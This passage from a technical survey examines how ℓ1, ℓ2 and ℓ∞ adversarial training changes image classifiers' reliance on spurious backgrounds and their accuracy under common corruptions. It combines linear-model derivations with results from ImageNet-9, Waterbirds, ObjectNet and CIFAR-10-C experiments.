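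Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference through the attacker's perturbation budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker must divide the budget among the features the model uses, while an ℓ∞ attacker can apply the full budget to every feature. Multiplying a feature by three changes the ℓ∞ case, because the same perturbation is then only a third as large relative to that feature.

The table gives the solutions for ρ = 0.8, σ_w = 0.1 and ε = 1. The errors are mean squared errors, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.01. In the last column, the spurious feature keeps its variance but no longer correlates with the core feature.

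| Training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error under attack | Clean error | Clean error after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1, s = 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| ℓ2, s = 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| ℓ∞, s = 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞, s = 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 1.38 |

A model that uses only the core feature can do no better than 0.92 under any of these attacks, so the spurious feature adds robustness as long as the correlation holds. In the last row, the model drops the core feature, and after the shift it does worse than a model that always predicts zero.

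Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the squared weights, which grew with the attack radius under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under strong ℓ1 attacks, it levelled off at three-fifths, the spurious features' share of all features, because the penalty makes all the weights equal. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model relied on the spurious features only after the researchers scaled them up.

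They then simulated a shift by adding random numbers to the coefficients that generate the spurious features. This raised error more in models trained on all the features than in models trained only on core features. The result follows from the weights, because the shift cannot affect a core-only model and raises another model's error, on average, in proportion to its squared weights on the spurious features.

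### Backgrounds in twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image networks behave this way, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each at five ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The spurious feature was usually the background.

One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, introduced in *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). In two versions of the dataset, each object appears on a background from another picture, taken from the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network with the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2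 radius 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in testing only half do. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer. All the ℓ2-trained networks and 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. Part of this gap may come from the new layer, since *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that retraining only the last layer on suitable data can make an ImageNet network rely less on backgrounds.

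Lower accuracy could also explain some of the larger gaps. Adversarial training at ℓ2 radius 5 reduces the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%, and less accurate networks can have larger gaps even without adversarial training. Among five ordinary networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the least accurate had a gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate had a gap of 7.8. But accuracy does not explain the difference between norms, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks come in pairs with similar clean accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 trained at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.5%, close to the 56.1% at ℓ2 radius 5.

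Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. The method comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022), which had already found that ℓ2 training makes ResNets relatively more sensitive to backgrounds. The score is the accuracy with a noisy background minus the accuracy with a noisy object, divided by the largest difference possible for the same average accuracy. A lower score means that the network depends less on the object. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70% and the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

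On a task with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training lowered this score. On a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ℓ2 training lowered it, but ℓ∞ training did not consistently. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 narrow classes, so smaller perturbations can make one background resemble another. The spurious features would then have a smaller scale, and ℓ∞ training would not favour them. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of the features.

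### ImageNet-C and ObjectNet

If adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, it should do the most harm when a shift breaks their correlation with the label. Moayeri and colleagues compared two shifts. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's common-corruption test, degrades both objects and backgrounds, so it leaves the correlation in place. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, contains photographs of household objects that workers took in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

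Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C by roughly the same proportion, but it lowered accuracy on ObjectNet by a larger proportion. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are less robust to shifts that break spurious correlations, even after allowing for their lower ImageNet accuracy.

A falling ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the ratio also falls among ordinary networks as their ImageNet accuracy falls. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that ImageNet accuracy predicts the ObjectNet accuracy of ordinary networks very well. The relationship is a line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). Suppose the shift always divides the odds by 4.5. A network with 75% accuracy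 on ImageNet then scores 40% on ObjectNet, and one with 55% scores 21%. The ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy falls from 0.53 to 0.39, although both networks lie on the same line.

Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far each network was above or below its line. Among networks with special training or extra data, doing better than expected under attack had a correlation of −0.19 with doing better than expected on ObjectNet. The negative sign agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding, but the correlation is weak.

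ObjectNet also changes more than backgrounds. Borji (2021) points out in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* that its scenes are more cluttered than ImageNet's and its objects vary more in size, rotation and occlusion. Cropping each picture to the labelled object raised accuracy by about 20 to 30 points, but accuracy was still much lower than on ImageNet. Rotation, which ℓ∞ training does not protect against, could cause some of the additional accuracy loss in adversarially trained networks. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are better evidence about backgrounds because those tests change little else.

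### Spurious features that improve robustness

The theory also implies that a spurious correlation can improve accuracy under attack if it still holds at test time. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images in five CIFAR-10 classes red and most in the other five green, then trained ordinary networks on them. Stronger correlation between tint and class improved accuracy both on clean images and under attack, and the gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so a typical attack could not remove it.

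This complicates the idea that adversarial examples come from spurious features. The tint, like the blue background in the section on robust features, is spurious but withstands small perturbations, so nothing in adversarial training discourages a network from using it.

When Moayeri and colleagues also tested a wider ResNet-50, the ℓ2-trained network at radius 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the ordinary network's. But some ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary network did. The regression model can explain why ℓ∞ training would leave spurious features unused, but not why it would reduce reliance on them.

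### How ℓ∞ training can reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer an explanation based on classification. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is normal with mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ with probability ζ and −yμ₂ otherwise, so ζ measures how biased the training data are. Each feature may consist of several numbers with covariance Σₙ, and its separability is

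mₙ = μₙᵀΣₙ⁻¹μₙ.

For a single number, this is the squared ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so a larger value means the two clusters overlap less.

The most accurate linear classifier on clean training data has weights Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ and τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂, where τ solves

τ = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂) ).

With ζ = ½ the spurious feature carries no information and τ is zero. With ζ above ½, τ is positive, so even ordinary training uses the spurious feature. A classifier with weights w labels a group with mean yμ_a correctly with probability

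½( 1 + erf( μ_a·w / √(2wᵀΣw) ) ),

where μ_a is (μ₁, μ₂) if the spurious feature agrees with the label and (μ₁, −μ₂) if it does not. The function erf is the error function, and the whole expression equals Φ(μ_a·w/√(wᵀΣw)). (For classifiers trained on perturbed data, the paper's main text omits the factor of ½ in front of erf, but the appendix derivation includes it.)

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model's weights change. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure. They train a classifier on clean data, use it to perturb every training example once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They test both classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. To make the attacks comparable, they set the ℓ2 radius to √d times the ℓ∞ radius.

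The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights, so the first classifier's attack is also the worst attack on the second if their weights have the same signs. The worst ℓ2 perturbation also depends on the relative sizes of the weights, so the first classifier's attack only approximates the worst attack on the second.

The next table applies the formulas to two single-number features, each with standard deviation 1, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Wang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, which gives smaller changes. The last three columns give accuracy on balanced test data.

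| Core mean μ₁ | Spurious mean μ₂ | Bias ζ | Clean training | ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 63.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

The ℓ∞ perturbations help in the first row, where the bias is moderate, and in the third, where the core feature is easier to separate. Wang and colleagues report gains under the same two conditions. The ℓ2 perturbations reduce accuracy in every row. The ℓ∞ gains are small compared with the loss in the last row, where the spurious feature is easier to separate.

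A rough explanation is that training shifts weight away from the feature that loses the larger share of its average signal to the attack. With 70% bias, the spurious feature's mean in the direction of the correct label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 removes a quarter of that signal but only a tenth of the core feature's, so training shifts weight towards the core feature. An ℓ2 attack concentrates on the feature with the larger weight, here the core feature. It removes 14% of the core signal and 7% of the spurious one, so training shifts weight towards the spurious feature.

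Wang and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data with two Gaussian features. The two-stage procedure and standard adversarial training both reproduced the main patterns. A few ℓ2 settings showed improvements, which the researchers attribute to noise because neighbouring settings showed none. They did not test image networks because separability is hard to measure or control in real images.

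### Why the two models disagree

Both models predict that ℓ2 training increases reliance on spurious features, and that ℓ∞ training can do so when those features are strong enough. ℓ∞ training can also reduce reliance in the classification model but not in the regression model, mainly because the two models have different starting points. In the regression model, the core features contain all the information the inputs carry about the target, so ordinary training already gives spurious features zero weight. In the classification model, the core feature is a noisy indicator of the label, so the spurious feature adds information and ordinary training already relies on it.

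The second assumption fits image networks better, because ordinary networks also lose accuracy when image backgrounds change. If a spurious feature is weak, the ℓ1 penalty from ℓ∞ training can shrink its weight, just as it removed the weak features in the earlier 100-dimensional example. That sparsity may have its own drawback, since *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) links ℓ∞ training to very uneven reliance on different pixels and to failures under noise and occlusion.

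The two papers also measure a feature's strength differently. Moayeri and colleagues use its scale, and Wang and colleagues use its separability. Multiplying a feature by three triples both its mean and its standard deviation, so its separability stays the same, but an attack of fixed radius does a third as much damage to it. In the examples that Wang and colleagues plot, every feature has variance 1, so a larger mean increases both separability and resistance to attack, and the plots cannot show which of the two matters. An experiment could tell them apart by rescaling a spurious feature, which leaves its separability unchanged.

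## What do the models predict about corruptions never seen in training?

Fog, blur and camera noise alter pixels in ways absent from the training images. Unlike the changes that make a spurious feature fail, they don't change the feature's link to the label. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, one formula gives the error under any corruption that adds a shift and noise to the input. According to this formula, the same adversarial training can lower the error under one corruption and raise it under another.

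### Error under a shift and added noise

Suppose a corruption adds a fixed shift m to every input, plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance C that is independent of the input. In the positive class, clean inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, so corrupted inputs have mean μ + m and covariance Σ + C. With b = 0, the score w·x is then normal with mean w·μ + w·m and variance wᵀ(Σ + C)w. The classifier errs when the score is negative, which happens with probability

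Φ( −(w·μ + w·m) / √(wᵀ(Σ + C)w) ).

For the negative class, the sign of w·m flips. The corruption affects the error only through w·m and wᵀCw, so its effect depends on its direction relative to the learned weights w. A shift perpendicular to w has no effect, however large it is.

The two-feature example from the section on robust features shows how much this matters. One feature has mean 1 and variance 1, the other mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights (1, 20). For ℓ2 adversarial training at radius 0.54, the formula that Kumano proves optimal gives (0.50, 0.20). Noise with σ = 0.3 raises the variance of the ordinary classifier's score from 5 to 5 + 0.09 × 401 = 41.1 but leaves its mean at 5, so the error is Φ(−5/6.41), or 21.8%. The table gives errors on the positive class, with all shifts towards the negative class.

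| Corruption | Ordinary training | ℓ2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Noise on both features, σ = 0.3 | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Noise on the high-variance feature only, σ = 1 | 2.1% | 22.3% |
| Shift of 0.5 in the high-variance feature | 2.2% | 28.1% |
| Shift of 0.2 in the low-variance feature | 32.7% | 15.9% |

If the same shift of 0.5 applies to both classes, accuracy rises on the negative class, which offsets part of the drop on the positive class. The average errors are then 1.5% and 16.9%.

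We can measure a classifier's exposure to a feature by how many standard deviations its score moves when that feature shifts by one unit. Adversarial training cuts exposure to the low-variance feature from 8.9 to 0.40 but raises exposure to the high-variance feature from 0.45 to 1.00. Some increase is unavoidable. If the features are independent with variances σᵢ², the exposures eᵢ of any linear classifier satisfy

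σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + … = 1,

so no training method can lower all of them at once.

Adversarial training also doesn't help at every noise level. The two classifiers have equal error at σ = 0.21, and below that the ordinary one is better. At σ = 0.3, the best training radius is 0.20, which gives an error of 12.6%, lower than that of either classifier in the table. Under the shift in the high-variance feature, any adversarial training increases the error, and a larger radius increases it more.

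*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) simplifies a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues that identifies the shift adversarial training prepares a classifier for. For any norm, let z be the allowed perturbation that minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). The best robust weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), which are also the best ordinary weights for data whose mean is μ − z. In the example, z is (0.50, 0.20), so the attacker cancels half of the high-variance feature's mean and almost all of the other's. Under exactly this shift, the ordinary classifier's error is 40.5% and the robust classifier's is 30.8%. A corruption that weakens the features in different proportions may favour the ordinary classifier.

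### The frequency prediction for photographs

In the Fourier transform of a photograph, low frequencies carry broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and found most of the energy at low frequencies. The high-variance feature in the two-feature example therefore stands for low frequencies, and the low-variance feature stands for high ones.

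The analogy also requires that low and high frequencies each predict the label. To check this, Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. A network trained only on coarse blobs of colour reached over 30% accuracy, and one trained only on high-frequency detail, almost invisible to people, reached 50%.

A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves Euclidean lengths, so ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise have the same form in frequencies as in pixels. If the frequencies are independent, ℓ2 adversarial training multiplies the ordinary weight on each one by

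σ²/(σ² + τ),

where σ² is the variance at that frequency and τ grows with the attack radius. Suppose, for illustration, that the variance at frequency f is 1/f² and τ is 0.01. Training then keeps 99% of the weight at frequency 1, half at frequency 10 and 6% at frequency 40. It acts like a filter that removes fine detail.

Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it is largest relative to the image at high frequencies, where ordinary weights are most vulnerable. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore hypothesise that adversarial training and noise training make a network rely more on low frequencies, which helps against noise but harms accuracy under fog and low contrast. To compare corruptions, they measure the share of the difference between the corrupted and original images that lies at high frequencies. With their filter on CIFAR-10,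 this share is 27²/32², or 71%, for noise that is uniform over frequencies.

This measure and the formula differ on blur. Yin and colleagues count many blurs as high-frequency corruptions because blurring mostly changes fine detail. But blur removes a high-frequency signal instead of adding noise to it. If it removes the low-variance feature completely, both classifiers in the example have an error of 15.9%. Blur can therefore erase the ordinary classifier's advantage but not reverse it, because that classifier's weights on the remaining features are still the best possible. If adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones on blurred photographs, the cause must be something this linear model leaves out.

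The prediction is also less certain for ℓ∞ training. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 and adding a checkerboard of +8/255 and −8/255 are perturbations at opposite ends of the frequency spectrum, but both are at corners of the same ℓ∞ ball and have equal ℓ2 length. The filter formula does not apply here because the ℓ1 penalty on pixel weights has no simple form in terms of frequencies.

### Corruptions that rescale or move the image

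The additive formula assumes that the corruption does not depend on the image. A loss of contrast does depend on it, because it pulls every pixel towards a grey level: x becomes g + c(x − g), where g is a uniform grey image and c is between 0 and 1. A linear classifier's score becomes

c(w·x + b) + (1 − c)(w·g + b).

In a linear model, lowering an image's contrast moves its score towards the score of a plain grey image. If the grey image's score is zero, no prediction changes. The difference between the original and the low-contrast image has the same mix of frequencies as the original, mostly low ones, so the frequency argument predicts harm where the exact calculation may show none. Any harm in a network must come from its response to plain grey or from its non-linear layers.

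Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, offer another explanation for the harm adversarial training did under fog, brightness and contrast changes on CIFAR-10. They suggest that these corruptions shrink pixel values, which makes a perturbation of fixed size relatively larger, and they recommend a smaller training radius. In the linear model, an attack of radius ε on an image at half contrast is equivalent to one of radius 2ε at full contrast, if the grey image scores zero. This would explain more errors under attack, but not errors on unattacked low-contrast images.

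The change made by a rotation or sideways shift also depends on the image. If a matrix A describes the movement, the new score is w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, and the size of w is a poor guide to how far this differs from w·x. Frequency does matter for a small sideways shift. On an image 32 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift preserves 98% of the signal at frequency 1, removes it at frequency 8 and reverses it at frequency 16, so low-frequency weights should withstand small shifts better. On MNIST, however, Engstrom and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network was far less accurate than the ordinary one under shifts of up to three pixels.

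Real fog both adds brightness and lowers contrast. To test whether fog's spectrum alone explains its effect, Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The additive formula instead predicts that training with noise of σ = 1 on the high-variance feature halves that feature's weight and slightly reduces the error under the shift of 0.5, from 2.2% to 2.0%.

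Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones, because more of an image's content is at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to low frequencies destroy the image's natural statistics. The frequency prediction is therefore more reliable for noise than for fog.

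### Guarantees for unseen perturbations

The simplest guarantee applies when a corruption stays inside the perturbation set used in training, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) call the foreseen case in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. The loss under the corruption cannot exceed the adversarial loss, because the attacker could have chosen the same change. For instance, the shift of 0.5 in the high-variance feature lies inside the training radius of 0.54, so the robust classifier's error under the shift (28.1%) cannot exceed its adversarial error (30.8%). This guarantee does not mean that the robust classifier does better than the ordinary one under every foreseen corruption. The ordinary classifier has no useful guarantee, since its adversarial error is 99.5%, but its error under this shift is only 2.2%.

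Few common corruptions stay inside the usual perturbation sets. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical ℓ2 length of 5.5, eleven times the usual radius of 0.5. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip under noise, motion blur and a saturation change. Each corruption has an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, thirty times the usual radius, and leaves the fruit recognisable. Another change of the same size turns the photograph into an image of a different class. Enlarging the ℓ∞ ball to contain the harmless corruptions would therefore require a classifier to ignore real changes of class.

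One proposed measure of a perturbation's threat depends on its direction. It projects the perturbation onto each direction that leads from an image to images of other classes, then divides each projection by the distance at which the class changes in that direction. The largest result is the perturbation's threat. The measure helps separate corruptions that preserve the label from those that change it. It cannot predict how much a corruption will degrade a given network's performance, because that depends on the network's weights as well as on the true classes.

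#### Distributions close to the training data

Yi and colleagues derive guarantees from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images must move to turn one distribution into another. The W∞ distance is at most r if every image can move by r or less. For the W2 distance, only the root-mean-square movement must be at most r, so a few images may move much farther.

Suppose that moving training images by up to 2r in ℓ∞ changes the loss by at most κ on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − θ, the loss on any distribution within W∞ distance r differs from the training loss by at most

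κ + M√( ((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ)) / n ),

where M is the largest possible loss, n the number of training images, d the number of pixel values and D the largest ℓ1 distance between two images. The W2 guarantee requires robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 2r/κ. For κ = 0.1, this is twenty times the distance it covers.

Apart from the square-root term, which allows for a finite sample, the W∞ guarantee restates the foreseen case, because if every image moves by at most r, an attacker with radius r could have made the same changes. The square-root term is very large for photographs. With 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size and r = 1, the whole range of a pixel, it falls below 1 only if D is below 0.14, which would require any two training images to be almost identical. The theorem explains why robustness to small perturbations should help on nearby distributions, but its bound on the loss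 is too large to be useful.

Distance also does not determine how much a corruption raises error. In the two-feature example, noise with σ = 0.3 moves the positive class by a W2 distance of 0.22, and the shift in the high-variance feature moves it by 0.50. The ordinary classifier's error rises by about 20 points under the noise and by one point under the shift.

#### The spread of a model's features

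Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal study the harder case, in which the test set T contains the training set S and further perturbations. They split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and define the variation of h over a perturbation set N as

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ],

where N(x) contains every version of x that the set allows. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of the classifier's output, and the output by at most σ_G per unit of the features, then

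adversarial loss on T − adversarial loss on S ≤ ρ · σ_G · V(h, T).

The designer does not know T and can only measure V(h, S). To bound V(h, T), Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every extractor h the model could learn. The function must approach zero as V(h, S) does.

For linear extractors and ℓp balls, such a function provably exists and is a straight line, provided the ratio of the extractor's largest to smallest singular value is bounded. With a single linear score, V(h, S) is twice the radius times the dual norm of w, so we can calculate the slope. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the slope is about 3.5 when training uses ℓ2 and the test adds ℓ∞, and about 380 when training uses ℓ∞ and the test adds ℓ1. In the second case, low variation in training guarantees very little.

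If S contains only the unchanged image, V(h, S) is always zero while V(h, T) can be positive, so no expansion function exists. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for ordinary training unless the choice of extractors is restricted.

To see whether networks behave similarly, Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This supports the assumption for those norms, but not for fog. When they added variation to the training loss in ℓ∞ training, union accuracy over several kinds of attack rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. They caution that the bounds can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack.

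The bound can also rank two models in the wrong order. If we scale both scores in the two-feature example to a standard deviation of 1, the variation over the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.54 is 9.6 for the ordinary classifier and 1.2 for the robust one. But the shift of 0.5 in the high-variance feature moves the robust score more, by 0.50 compared with 0.22 for the ordinary score. This happens because the variation measures movement in the worst direction, and the corruption acts in a different direction. The later bound by Dai and colleagues does not require T to contain S, but it also depends on the largest movement of the outputs.

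### Why some assumption about the corruption is necessary

Suppose two training methods produce weights w_a and w_b that point in different directions. Then some shift is perpendicular to w_a but not to w_b. It leaves the first classifier's errors unchanged, and if it is large enough and has the right sign, it makes the second classifier misclassify almost every input of one class. Another shift does the reverse. In the two-feature example, a shift of (−2, 0.1) leaves the ordinary classifier's error at 1.3% and raises the robust one's to 81%. A shift of (0.20, −0.50) leaves the robust classifier's error at 14.0% and raises the ordinary one's to 98%.

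Even when the corruption is fixed in advance, the effect of adversarial training depends on the data. Suppose the corruption always lowers the first coordinate by 0.5 and training uses ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.54. If the first coordinate is the high-variance feature, adversarial training raises the error from 2.2% to 28.1%. If we swap the two features, it lowers the error from 98.7% to 18.9%. Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the data for spurious features.

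A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the new corruption to what training covered. The assumption can limit the corruption's size, as in the foreseen case, or the extractors a model can learn, as in the expansion function. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) instead gives the learner access to an attack that finds the learner's mistakes. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) observes that small perturbations keep the test distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the training data. In other problems, it notes, a feature's distribution can move arbitrarily far, so those problems need different assumptions.

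ℓ2 adversarial training would be directly justified if corruptions were random shifts, equally likely in every direction. Their average effect would then match that of Gaussian noise, and the weights that are best under an ℓ2 attack are also best under Gaussian noise of a matching strength, as shown in the section on robust features. This argument does not cover fog and low contrast, because the shifts they cause are more likely in some directions than in others.

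### Predictions that experiments can test

For image networks, the linear analysis suggests several predictions:

1. Relative to ordinary training, ℓ2 adversarial training should help more against additive corruptions with a larger share of high-frequency energy, and should do harm when that share is small.
2. Adding a single wave of fixed length to every image should cause more errors in the adversarially trained network at the lowest frequencies, and more errors in the ordinary network at high frequencies. This is the most direct test of the formula, since the wave is a pure shift.
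3. Networks trained with Gaussian noise and with ℓ2 attacks should gain and lose on the same additive corruptions, because the linear model gives both the same form of weights. Networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks may differ.
4. Ordinary training should be better under very weak noise and worse under strong noise, and the best training radius should grow with the noise.
5. Blur should narrow the gap between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network without reversing it.
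6. High-frequency share should predict the effects of contrast changes and rotation less well than those of additive noise.
7. A corruption that stays inside the training set's radius should never cause more errors than the worst-case attack on the same network. If it does, the attack was too weak.

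## Do image networks behave as the models predict?

The linear analysis predicts the effect of adversarial training well for noisy images but badly for blurred ones. The table gives the outcome for each prediction.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 adversarial training helps against additive corruptions with much high-frequency energy and harms under those with little | Supported, but frequency alone does not explain fog |
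| A low-frequency wave causes more errors in the adversarially trained network, and a high-frequency wave in the ordinary one | Supported |
| Noise training and ℓ2 training gain and lose on the same additive corruptions | Supported |
| Ordinary training is better under very weak noise and worse under strong noise | Supported |
| The best training radius grows with the noise | Untested |
| Blur narrows the gap between the networks without reversing it | Contradicted |
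| High-frequency share predicts the effects of contrast and rotation less well than those of noise | Indirect support for contrast, untested for rotation |
| A corruption inside the training radius never causes more errors than the worst-case attack | Consistent with noise tests, but most benchmark corruptions are too large to test it |

### Noise, fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues tested three kinds of training on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption test. For adversarial training, they used ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise to the training images, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

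| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, without Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training both raised average accuracy by almost five points, but greatly reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% and 19.4%, respectively. In the heaviest fog, it fell from 76.6% to 44.2% and 38.0%. When σ ranged up to 0.4, noise training also lowered the average, to 74.7%.

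Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. Yin and colleagues tested what appears to be the same adversarially trained network, since its accuracies match almost exactly. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the benchmark's own measure, mean corruption error, from 100 to 108. That measure divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, so it gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Adversarial training raised the error under brightness changes from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6, and cut the error under shot noise from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.53.

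### Waves and filters

Common corruptions differ in many ways besides frequency, so Yin and colleagues also made perturbations that differ in frequency alone. They added a single wave of ℓ2 length 4 to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error at every frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet, but they did not test an adversarially trained network there.

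The difference at low frequencies was clearer when Yin and colleagues used filtered random noise, rescaled to an ℓ2 length of 8 in each colour channel, or about a quarter of the brightness range per pixel. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the others when the noise contained only a 3 × 3 block of the lowest frequencies, but it did much worse than both when the noise contained only high frequencies.

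In the linear model, this pattern arises because the weights move towards low frequencies, so attacks that follow a network's gradient should move that way too. Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks on the ordinary network were spread evenly over frequencies, while those on the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies.

They also trained networks without adversarial attacks but with a filter on the input, which changes the frequencies the networks can use. The table gives their ImageNet results.

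| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 42.9% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Behind a low-pass filter | 70.8% | 48.9% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Behind a high-pass filter | 75.0% | 38.4% | 64.6% | 49.1% |

The low-pass filter had the same kind of effect as adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the high-pass filter had the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by only 2 points under fog compared with 14 under shot noise. These results are good evidence that reliance on low frequencies contributes to the losses under fog and contrast.

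### Small training radii

The adversarially trained network in these experiments was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but the clearest predictions are about ℓ2 training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 radii, most of them far smaller than the usual 0.5. The table shows some of their results, where radius 0 is the ordinary network.

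| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
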